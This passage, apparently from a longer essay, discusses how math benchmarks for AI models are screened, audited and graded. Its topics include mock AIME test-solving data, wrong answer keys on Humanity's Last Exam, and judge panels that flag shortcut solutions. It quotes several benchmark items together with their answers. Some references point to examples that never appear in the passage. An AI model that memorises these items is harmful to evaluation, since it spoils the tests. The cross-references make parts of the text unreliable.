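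Short-answer contests can automate part of this. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024 Report* (Chen, 2024) describes a practice AIME written by students in Chen's training programme, OTIS. Test-solvers use a website that gives them one problem and 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how hard the author thinks it is. They can enter as many answers as they like, and the site immediately shows whether each one is right. It also records the number of attempts and the time taken. The following year, "serious" test-solvers also had to start the timer before seeing the problem (Chen, 2025, *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*).

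The table gives the results for five problems from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests. The times are for people who were right on their first attempt.

| Problem | Fastest | Median | Right first time | Right eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no. 9: a random triangle in a circle | 0:22 | 1:58 | 11 | 16 |
| 2024, no. 12: rubber bands on a grid | 3:00 | 19:19 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 I, no. 8: the largest value of a sum | 0:41 | 4:51 | 4 | 12 |
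| 2025 I, no. 14: unit fractions adding up to 1/315 | 0:07 | 11:41 | 8 | 9 |
| 2026, no. 14: labels on a 13-sided polygon | – | – | 0 | 1 |

One test-solver solved the fractions problem in seven seconds, although the median time was almost twelve minutes. They may have known the problem, guessed, or started the timer late. Chen warns readers not to take these figures too seriously, partly because the wording often changed between test-solving and the contest.

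The website also can't detect a fakesolve, because it records answers but not arguments. In the 2025 problem about a sum, solvers must find the largest value of *ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* when *a* to *e* are positive whole numbers that add up to 60. A solver might guess that *a*, *d* and *e* should all be 1, the smallest possible value. The sum is then (*b* + 1)(*c* + 1) with *b* + *c* = 57, and its largest value is 29 × 30 = 870. This answer is correct, but the solver hasn't shown that no other choice does better, which is the main difficulty of the problem. The website would still record a success, as it would for a full proof.

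A setter can discover the shortcut only by asking test-solvers how they got their answers. The setter can then change the problem so that the faulty argument gives a wrong answer, ask for a proof or drop the problem. According to vEnhance, FrontierMath's organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers seemed guessable from a pattern in a few cases. Some guessable problems may still have got through. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a FrontierMath contributor wrote that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as critical, but reported that another, Daniel Litt, had not fully taken in the requirement.

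### Problems that setters changed

The 2024 rubber-band problem asks how many ways there are to cover every edge of a triangular grid exactly once with closed rubber bands. The wording was hard to follow, so the editors wanted to illustrate it with a smaller grid. The smallest useful one has two edges along each side and 27 coverings. Chen explains that this was too many to draw and the form of the number would give away the method. The editors instead showed only the ten coverings that use exactly two rubber bands.

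The number 27 is a strong hint because the total number of coverings is the product of the numbers of independent choices at each grid point. A covering pairs up the edges that meet at each point. There is one way to pair two edges, three ways to pair four and 15 ways to pair six. The small grid has three points where four edges meet, so it has 3³ = 27 coverings. A grid with four edges along each side has nine such points and three where six edges meet, so it has 3⁹ × 15³ = 66,430,125 coverings. A contestant who sees 27 next to a picture of the small grid could easily guess this rule without understanding why it works.

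The random-triangle problem also changed. Its draft placed three random points on a circle of radius 1 and asked for the expected squared distance from the circle's centre to the triangle's orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet. The answer is 3, which is easy to guess. The final version's answer is 432, which is what the draft would give for a radius of 12. Chen does not give a reason for the change. The new answer is less likely to be guessed, but solvers can still work out 3*r*² for any radius *r* if they know that the orthocentre is the sum of the three points, treated as vectors from the centre. Chen notes that students who have seen this fact solve the problem very quickly, while others find it tough.

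Some of the editors' changes gave contestants a warning instead. In one geometry problem, the correct answer is a radius of 648. Chen expected some people to give the diameter by mistake, so he chose the numbers to make the diameter 1,296, which is above the AIME's maximum answer of 999. Another problem asks how many combinations of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The correct answer is 640, but a contestant who overlooks one condition gets 1,200, which is also out of range. Even with this warning, only 6 of 92 contestants solved it. Such warnings help contestants who make small slips, but an item that tests whether a model notices a condition should not warn the model when it misses that condition. The item's author can avoid the warning by leaving out the answer range or by making the careless answer fall within it.

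### An impossible problem that contestants solved

Contestants can get the intended answer even when a problem's conditions are impossible to satisfy. Chen (2026) reports in *OTIS Mock AIME 2026 Report* that problem 13 originally described a quadrilateral that cannot exist, yet most contestants who found the intended solution still got the answer the setters wanted.

The problem concerns a quadrilateral *ABCD* whose corners lie on a circle. The angle at *C* is 45°, the area is 2026(1 + √2), and *BC* and *CD* are whole numbers. Contestants must find the shorter of these two sides. If the perimeter is *p*, the intended solution leads to

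(*p* − 2*BC*)(*p* − 2*CD*) = 8,104.

The two factors must be 4 and 2,026. The first version gave *p* = 3,000, so *BC* and *CD* were 487 and 1,498, in either order, and the expected answer was 487. But for the given area, *AB* × *AD* + *BC* × *CD* must also be about 13,834. Since 487 × 1,498 is 729,526, *AB* × *AD* would have to be negative, which is impossible for two lengths.

A few days after the contest opened, the organisers changed the perimeter to 2,048, which makes the answer 11, and accepted both 11 and the original answer, 487. Contestants who answered 487 had used the equation to find the only possible candidate without checking that it worked. A contestant who pointed out that no such quadrilateral exists would have been marked wrong under the original key.

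Test-solving may have missed the mistake because the numbers changed later. Three people solved the problem before the contest, but the draft had given different measurements and asked for the area. In 2024, the editors also rewrote the problem that had the overlooked condition so many times that nobody test-solved the final version properly, and Chen underestimated how hard it was. Setters need to retest a problem after changing its numbers, even if the method stays the same.

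### When the solver is an AI model

Contest setters want problems that need a new idea, little calculation and no specialist knowledge, because contestants have only a pencil, paper and a few hours. vEnhance points out that FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two. FrontierMath assumes that the solver can run code and consult a large body of mathematics, so its problems can demand both heavy calculation and specialist knowledge. They can also replace "write a proof" with "write a program", which allows serious questions with short answers. Reused contest problems lack this benefit, because setters chose them for people without computers.

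Epoch AI uses 45 problems from the mock AIME as an AI benchmark. Problem 13 of the 2024 mock AIME is about the numbers *n* up to 2,024 for which 2,024 divides exactly one of *n*²² − 1 and *n*⁴⁰ − 1. The setters made it harder by asking for the sum of these numbers instead of how many there are, partly to hide that it was a counting problem. Only 13 of 92 contestants solved it. ChatGPT 4, a model that is now long out of date, wrote a short program that tried all 2,024 numbers and added up those that worked. Asking for the sum added a step for people but made no difference to the program.

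Some problems have too many cases to check one by one, but a slightly cleverer program can still solve them. The 2026 polygon problem asks how many ways there are to label the 13 corners with numbers from 1 to 14 so that no run of neighbouring labels adds up to a multiple of 15. Only 6 of 108 contestants solved it. There are about 800 trillion labellings, but a solver can go round the polygon adding up the labels and keep only the remainder of each running total after dividing by 15. In a valid labelling these remainders are never zero and never repeat, and one further rule covers runs that pass the starting corner. For each of the 14 possible final remainders, a program only has to track which remainders have already appeared, which means at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets. It can count the 32,768 valid labellings in seconds, so a solver who uses it doesn't have to find the published proof that only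 eight final remainders are possible and that each allows 2¹² labellings.

Banning code removes this advantage but not the others. Epoch AI argued in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that evaluators should not give models Python for the AIME or HMMT, because people are meant to take these contests by hand. But even without code, models can do far more calculation than a contestant would attempt. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* describes OpenAI's o1 solving a geometry problem with a long and correct coordinate calculation that a person would not try. The solution is valid but does not show the geometric insight that the setter may have wanted. Models have also been trained on far more mathematics than any contestant has read, so they are much more likely to recall facts like the one about the orthocentre.

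The share of contestants who solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists shortcuts by a model. Test-solving is still useful if the test-solvers have the same tools as the model, including code and reference works, and enough time to use them. The evaluator should ask some of them to look for the answer by any means, because people trying to solve a problem properly may never look for a shortcut.

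A handful of test-solvers can easily miss a shortcut. If each has a 10% chance of noticing it, five people will all miss it 59% of the time, ten people 35% and 25 people 7%. Larger groups therefore help considerably, provided their members don't all think alike. An evaluator should also record each solver's first answer separately, since a site that immediately marks each attempt lets people correct a bad guess.

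Checking that a problem is new takes more work for an AI evaluation than for the IMO. IMO team leaders only have to say whether they know the problem, but a model may know a theorem that makes a new problem easy. The item writer therefore has to search for the result the item depends on, as well as for the item itself.

The IMO's marking rules need little change for AI evaluations. An evaluator can write the marking scheme before seeing any model's solution and have two people apply it independently. The scheme should state how much credit to give a correct answer without a derivation, because markers who know the answer matches the key may grade the argument for it too generously.

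## Screening draft items with AI models and outside experts

Contest setters with a few dozen drafts can ask each test-solver how they reached an answer. The makers of a large AI benchmark may receive thousands, many in subjects that few people know well, so they rely on screening, which means keeping or rejecting a draft based on how chosen models or people perform on it. Some keep only the drafts that current models fail. Others have people attempt the items and compare the results of experts with those of people outside the field.

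### Keeping the drafts that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI built from 2,500 hard questions in many academic subjects. Specialists wrote the questions and competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Before submitting a draft, they had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image.

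A draft with an exact answer, such as a number or a name, could go forward only if every model got it wrong. That rule would be too harsh for multiple-choice drafts, which had at least five options. If six models each picked at random among five options, at least one would be right 74% of the time, so the rule would reject most items on which the models were only guessing. Phan and colleagues therefore allowed some correct answers, but they give two versions of the rule. In the main text, the models must do worse on average than random guessing, while in an appendix, one model may be right. The two versions agree for a five-option item without an image, since one correct answer in six is 17%, below the 20% expected by chance, but they conflict for one with an image, since one in four is 25%.

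Screening with AI models left about 13,000 drafts from over 70,000 attempts. In the first round of human review, reviewers with graduate degrees gave each draft one to three reviews. They scored the draft and helped its author make it precise, hard to look up and answerable in only one way. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Reviewers did not have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

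The first release, in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The makers then looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it. According to Scale AI, they checked these by hand, removed the ones that were easy to find online and replaced some of those with others from a backup pool.

### Experts against skilled outsiders

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, relied much more on having people answer the questions. It has 448 four-option items in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% if one discounts clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question.

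Rein and colleagues called the questions "Google-proof" because skilled outsiders with web access usually failed to answer them. Experts scored 65% and outsiders 34%. Correcting for random guesses among four options lowers these scores to 53% and 12%, which widens the gap. But the term describes what people could find in 2023, and a model may have learned the relevant facts in training. Both groups also saw the options, so some of the experts may have eliminated distractors instead of deriving the answer.

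The best-known part of the benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 items that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This is strong evidence that the set as a whole is hard for outsiders, but weaker evidence about any one item, because only three outsiders tried each. If every outsider had a 60% chance of answering an item correctly, at least two of the three would still get it wrong 35% of the time.

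### How a screen multiplies wrong keys

Suppose authors submit 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them, or 5%, have a wrong answer key. If the models fail 20% of the 950 sound drafts, 190 of those pass the screen. Nearly all of the 50 wrongly keyed drafts also pass, because a model that answers correctly doesn't match the key. About 240 drafts then reach the reviewers, and about 21% of them have wrong keys.

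In general, if a share *w* of drafts have wrong keys and the models fail a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after the screen is

*w*/(*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Better models make *f* smaller, which raises the share of wrong keys even if authors are as careful as before.

| Share of sound drafts that the models fail | Wrong keys among the drafts kept, if 5% began with one |
|---|---|
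| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 72% |

Requiring experts to agree with the key instead lowers the share of wrong keys. Suppose two experts must both choose the keyed answer, and each does so on 65% of sound items but only 10% of wrongly keyed ones. If their answers are independent, about 401 of the 950 sound drafts pass, along with an average of 0.5 wrongly keyed drafts, so wrong keys make up about 0.1% of the items that pass. Experts who learned from the same textbooks can share a misconception, so the true figure would be higher. This screen also rejects many sound items that are too hard for the experts.

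On Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of logged attempts led to a draft that went to reviewers. If nearly every draft with a wrong answer key passed the model screen, wrong keys were about five times as common among the drafts under review as among the attempts. This is only a rough estimate, since an author may have made several attempts at one question. Retrying is also a problem because if models solve a question 80% of the time, they have a 67% chance of failing at least once in five tries, and an author who rewords the question each time may end up with the version that the models misread.

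### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions in full. After a first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with the kinds of faults the students had found, and checked a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, that figure could be off by about five percentage points either way.

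In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a much worse result for chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only questions in these subjects. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that admitted only questions that leading models failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to how little time reviewers spent on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

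Phan and colleagues replied with their own review, in which several experts checked each question in biology, chemistry and health. They estimated the disagreement rate at 18%, or 25% with a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an error. An answer key that conflicts with one published paper is not necessarily wrong, and two experts may disagree because the question is ambiguous. But even 18% is too high for a benchmark used to compare models that score a few points apart.

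In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 items. Outside specialists judged the question, the key and the reference solution separately, several models attempted each item eight times, and a further group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The figure of 668 understates how many items had the right key, because many of the revisions changed only the reference solution, which is not used in scoring.

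One item with a wrong answer key concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The item asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both roles. The answer key was "less than 1", on the grounds that different calculations on a graphics chip give slightly different results. The algorithm itself gives exactly 1, so a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

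The repairs raised every model's score. The middle columns below cover all text-only items, and the last two cover only those whose question or key changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
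| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These results also give an estimate of how many items had a fault that could affect the score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed items and 10 points overall, so the changed items must be about 26% of the total. The gains of most other models give nearly the same figure. The figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys, but it is close to what we would expect from the worked example.

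The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Models proposed some of the repairs, and although experts made the final decisions, they may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give. That would raise the scores of models in general, including those that proposed no repairs.

### Comparing models inside and outside the screen

Screening also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage on the finished benchmark. Suppose two equally good models each solve 60 of 100 sound drafts, including 45 that both solve. If the benchmark keeps only the 40 drafts that the first model failed, the second solves 15 of them (38%), while the first solves none unless its answers vary between runs.

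A model's answers to the same question can change between runs. A draft that o1 could solve in 30% of attempts had a 70% chance of getting past o1, and o1 could then solve the finished item on a later run. This is one reason the screening models scored a little above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used for screening, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Its half-point lead over o1 is not evidence that it was the better model, because the organisers had selected the exact-answer questions partly because o1 failed them.

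The handicap matters less when all the models compared are newer than those used for screening, though a new model may still share some failures with an older one from the same developer. Wrong answer keys affect newer models too, but they may not change the ranking. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, the order on the full set stayed the same after the repairs, although GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the changed items alone.

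### What a screen can tell the writer

Writers who believe something false will usually still believe it when they reread their own item. Writers also know what they meant by an ambiguous phrase, so they may not notice that it has another reading. Independent solvers can expose both faults, but only if someone reads their answers instead of just counting the failures.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU items. They used answers the models agreed on to find keys worth disputing. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 proved to be wrong, so at least 1.2% of the items tested had incorrect keys. MMLU's makers did not select its items to defeat these models, which may help explain why the rate is so much lower than on Humanity's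 Last Exam.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, but a good item built around a tempting mistake can also lead all of them to the same wrong answer. The writer can use this agreement to decide which keys to check first. An expert who has not seen the key should then solve the item, because a plausible error is much easier to accept once the expert has seen the author's solution.

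Writers often misjudge which answers are easy to look up, and running models with and without web search helps identify them. Keeping only the items that the chosen models fail also removes those they can already solve by a shortcut. This offers less protection against later models. Ovcharov found that a filter built with one model let through items that a stronger model could answer from the options alone. A model's failure also does not show that the crux stopped it, since it may have misread the stem or made an arithmetic error.

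### HLE-Diamond and repeated screening

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI issued HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) calls it "refined" but does not explain how the makers chose the questions. Their method matters for interpreting the scores, because removing questions with wrong answer keys would raise scores, while removing questions that models already solved would lower them and increase the share of questions with wrong keys.

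Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt at each question, without tools, and has another model compare their answers with the answer key. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning but 50% on knowledge. If models seldom match a wrong key, a score of 78% means that at most about 22% of the reasoning keys can be wrong. By the same reasoning, up to 42% of the knowledge keys could be wrong, a limit too loose to be very useful.

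Screens go out of date quickly. In the makers' own tests in early 2025, o1 scored 8% on the full Humanity's Last Exam, and about a year later Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the original text-only questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its index because the leading models had saturated it. Because progress is so uneven, it makes more sense to repeat the screen whenever a model clearly stronger than the screening models appears than to follow a fixed timetable. The search check should likewise be repeated when someone publishes solutions. Phan and colleagues plan a version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Rolling, which they will update with corrections and new questions.

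Repeated screening can remove only the items that every model reliably solves, rather than keep only those that every model fails. Artificial Analysis made its harder test from CritPt v2 by dropping only the 30 challenges that seven models always solved. Each of the seven lost the same 30 successes, so the change did not favour any of them, but it made the scores look lower. GPT-6 Astra's 72% on the remaining 40 would be 84% on all 70 if it also solved the other 30. Any wrong answer keys left in the smaller set would also affect scores more, since two would make up 5% of the challenges instead of 3%. An evaluator who wants to track progress therefore has to run the older models again on the new set, or keep reporting scores on the old one too.

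## Grading the derivation as well as the answer

If an answer is easy to guess, an evaluator can require the written solution to establish it before giving credit, as olympiad markers do. An author can then keep a good question whose answer happens to be 1, or ask one that has no short answer. Grading becomes harder, because someone has to read each solution and decide whether it uses the target reasoning or a shortcut.

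### Building a judge for shortcuts

Ren and colleagues first had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They deliberately included 107 solutions that an early AI judge had flagged as shortcuts, so that there would be enough examples to study. The experts did not know the judge's verdicts. Each solution had a single labeller, who later reviewed their own labels. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions overall and 45.9% of those in mathematics.

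The researchers used 180 of the labelled solutions to refine their instructions to AI judges and kept 120 for a final test. In the final version, a panel of the same three models judges each solution by majority vote. The panel is given the problem and the solution but not the answer key, so it cannot simply treat wrong answers as shortcuts. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must both flag it.

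The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. That is only about 10 percentage points more than a judge that never flagged a shortcut would have achieved, because the experts found no shortcut in about 65% of solutions.

| Subject | Panel's agreement with experts | Agreement if a judge never flags anything | Share of experts' shortcuts that the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.6% | 54.1% | 76% |
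| Physics | 81.6% | 73.5% | 58% |
| Chemistry | 64.9% | 67.0% | 44% |
| All | 75.4% | 64.8% | 61% |

The panel is clearly useful in mathematics, but in chemistry it agreed with the experts slightly less often than a judge that flags nothing would have. To spot a shortcut in a chemistry solution, a judge often has to redo the work, for example by calculating the metal content of compounds that the solution never considered.

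Overall, the panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions the experts considered clean. These error rates alone do not support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the true shortcut rates must be higher than the ones they report. If only 10% of solutions contained a shortcut, the panel would flag about 21% of all solutions, 6% correctly and 15% wrongly. At these error rates, it would report too many shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%.

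But the labelled sample contained unusually many suspicious solutions, so false alarms are probably rarer elsewhere. When the researchers corrected their early judge's results for this sampling, the estimated rate of shortcuts rose in every subject. In physics, for example, it rose from about 13% to 22%. The panel therefore probably undercounts shortcuts on hard problems, though perhaps not for every model.

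### How many correct answers were shortcuts

Ren and colleagues then ran the panel on 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and items from Humanity's Last Exam. It flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 2.2% on a separate set of easy textbook problems. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, since the researchers used only strong ones on the easy set. When they counted only the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 16.1% for competition problems and 26.3% for Humanity's Last Exam, while the rate for the easy set was still 2.2%.

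These rates include solutions with wrong answers, which earn no credit anyway. To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly without a shortcut. For *N* items, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the answer to item *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *H*ᵢ be 1 if the judge finds a shortcut and 0 otherwise. Then

derivation-adjusted accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *C*ᵢ(1 − *H*ᵢ).

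Adjusted accuracy is ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that involved no shortcut. GPT-5.5, for example, was right on 48.1% of items and used a shortcut for 21.0% of its correct answers, so its adjusted accuracy is 0.481 × 0.790, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers that were shortcuts | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
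| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

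After the adjustment, Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. The voting rule may explain some of Gemini's rise. Gemini is one of the three judges, so its own solutions were flagged only if both of the others agreed, whereas any two of the three could flag a solution by GPT-5.5. The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, had the same advantage.

The usual shortcut depends on the subject. In physics, 65.5% of shortcuts involved asserting a formula instead of deriving it, and in chemistry 60.1% involved guessing the answer, usually by recalling a compound. Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing made up about a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics but at most 7% in the other subjects. These shares are approximate because the early judge often disagreed with the experts about which kind of shortcut a solution used. Still, they suggest that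 hiding patterns in small cases will do little to prevent shortcuts on a chemistry item if a solver can recall the right compound.

The labels have weaknesses too. Only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree. Without that rate, readers can't tell how close 75.4% is to the best any judge could do. The judges also had to infer what each item tested from the problem alone, and they were instructed to expect a principled derivation. This can lead to questionable verdicts, as with the six consecutive primes, where a conclusive search did establish the answer. Verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. On one sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

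### Telling models not to take shortcuts

An evaluator can also ask the model to avoid shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tried four such instructions on the three panel models, using hard problems from all three subjects. Each instruction allowed the model to abstain by saying that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Abstained | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
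| Solve the problem step by step (standard) | 41.5% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Do not use any of the listed shortcuts | 38.3% | 13.2% | 34.8% |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6% | 16.5% | 34.1% |
| Derive the answer, or search exhaustively if no analytic method exists | 39.8% | 13.1% | 35.1% |
| Name the method first, then label each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 22.5% | 31.3% |

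The last instruction, which was the strictest, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4. So a little over half of the lost credit had come from shortcuts, and the rest from solutions that the panel would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points of derivation-adjusted accuracy and Gemini only 0.6, which suggests that scores under this instruction partly reflect how cautious a model becomes. Most abstentions replaced wrong answers, whose share fell from 58.5% to 44.2%.

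The instruction that permits exhaustive search looks like a better choice because it removed some shortcuts without reducing the number of accepted derivations. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, derivation-adjusted accuracy would have risen once they had to try. It hardly rose on these problems. But on competition mathematics alone, asking for proof that the answer was the only possible one raised it from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models sometimes take a shortcut when they could derive the answer.

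### Answer scores and proof scores

Derivation-adjusted accuracy is more lenient than olympiad marking, because a solution with no shortcut can still contain mistakes. IMO-ProofBench, part of Luong and colleagues' IMO-Bench set of olympiad benchmarks, is stricter. Human experts mark proofs from 0 to 7 on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The table compares its scores with those on IMO-AnswerBench, which checks only the final answer.

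| Model (2025) | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

GPT-5's scores of 65.6% on the short-answer problems and 20.0% on the advanced proofs come from different problems, so the drop does not show that it guessed two-thirds of its short answers. The short-answer problems are altered versions of old ones, while IMO medallists wrote 18 of the 30 advanced proof problems specially for the benchmark. Proofs, unlike short answers, can also earn partial credit. GPT-5 scored 59.0% on the basic proofs, not far below its short-answer score.

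Gemini Deep Think led Grok 4 by 6.9 points on short answers and 47.1 points on advanced proofs. Both models faced the same two sets of problems, so the short-answer scores alone did not show the large difference in their ability to write proofs. Google had used these benchmarks while developing Deep Think, which may have widened the gap.

Asking for a proof does not prevent contamination. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the advanced problems from the 2025 USAMO but 11.1% on the new ones. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models overfitted to familiar problems.

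AI graders are more reliable for comparing models than for marking a single proof. With a reference solution and marking guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 14 models average scores that correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. In a harder test without these aids, the best grader chose the correct category out of four for individual proofs only 54.0% of the time. Averaging over 30 problems hides many individual mistakes but does not help an evaluator who needs to know whether a particular proof is right.

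These scores are now far out of date. The journalist Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks on the 2026 IMO, up from the 35 out of 42 that the leading AI systems scored a year earlier.

Models have also improved on research problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but not yet published. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in June 2026. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Incorrect solutions lost points, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong solution.

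A system based on Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Yet Kimi K3 had the highest derivation-adjusted accuracy of the eleven models that Ren and colleagues tested. Evidently, a model that avoids shortcuts on competition problems and exam questions can't necessarily write a research proof, though ten problems are a small sample and the system around the model may have contributed to the failure.

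About 30 experts marked the October solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Citations help a grader decide whether a model has applied an established theorem or asserted the result it should have proved.

### Checking each step

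Another approach is to check every step of a solution. Ren and colleagues mention IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems on which the best models score substantially lower when graders check each step. Inequalities suit this approach because their answers are often easy to guess. In the earlier problem about three numbers that add up to 15, a grader checking each step should reject the unsupported assumption that the numbers are equal.

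Such a drop doesn't measure only shortcuts, because solutions without them also contain mistakes. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with correct answers, it found errors in 85.3% of the 109 solutions that used shortcuts and 53.0% of the 117 that didn't. These counts imply that about 60% of the flagged solutions used shortcuts, although Ren and colleagues report about 42%. On either figure, a step error is weak evidence that a solution used a shortcut.

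Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, give the checker more guidance. For each of 150 problems, they wrote a short list of the intermediate claims that a correct solution needs, usually two to ten. An AI judge checks each step of a model's solution against this list and marks the step valid or invalid. The step score is the share of valid steps, on a scale of 0 to 10, reduced further if the first error comes early. The best score was 5.8 for final answers alone, and 5.14 when the steps counted for 70% and the answer for 30%.

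The list specifies what a judge should look for, which addresses the problem of having to infer what an item tests. But the scoring rule also deducts points when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference, with a larger penalty for fewer. A model that finds a valid three-step proof can therefore lose points because the reference has five. The AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.64, so small score differences between models mean little.

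Step annotations are only as good as the solution they are based on. In one benchmark item, the task is to combine the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6 with the highest possible score. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching 6 earns six more. The reference solution scores 14 points with three divisions, one addition and one subtraction, and includes the claim that this is the maximum.

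If each number appears once, there are five operations, so the maximum score is 16, which requires using only multiplication and division. A score of 16 is impossible because 91 is the only number divisible by 7, so nothing can cancel its factor of 7. But the reference solution doesn't rule out 15 points, so a model that copied its reasoning would have found a candidate without proving that it was the best.

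### Proofs that a computer checks

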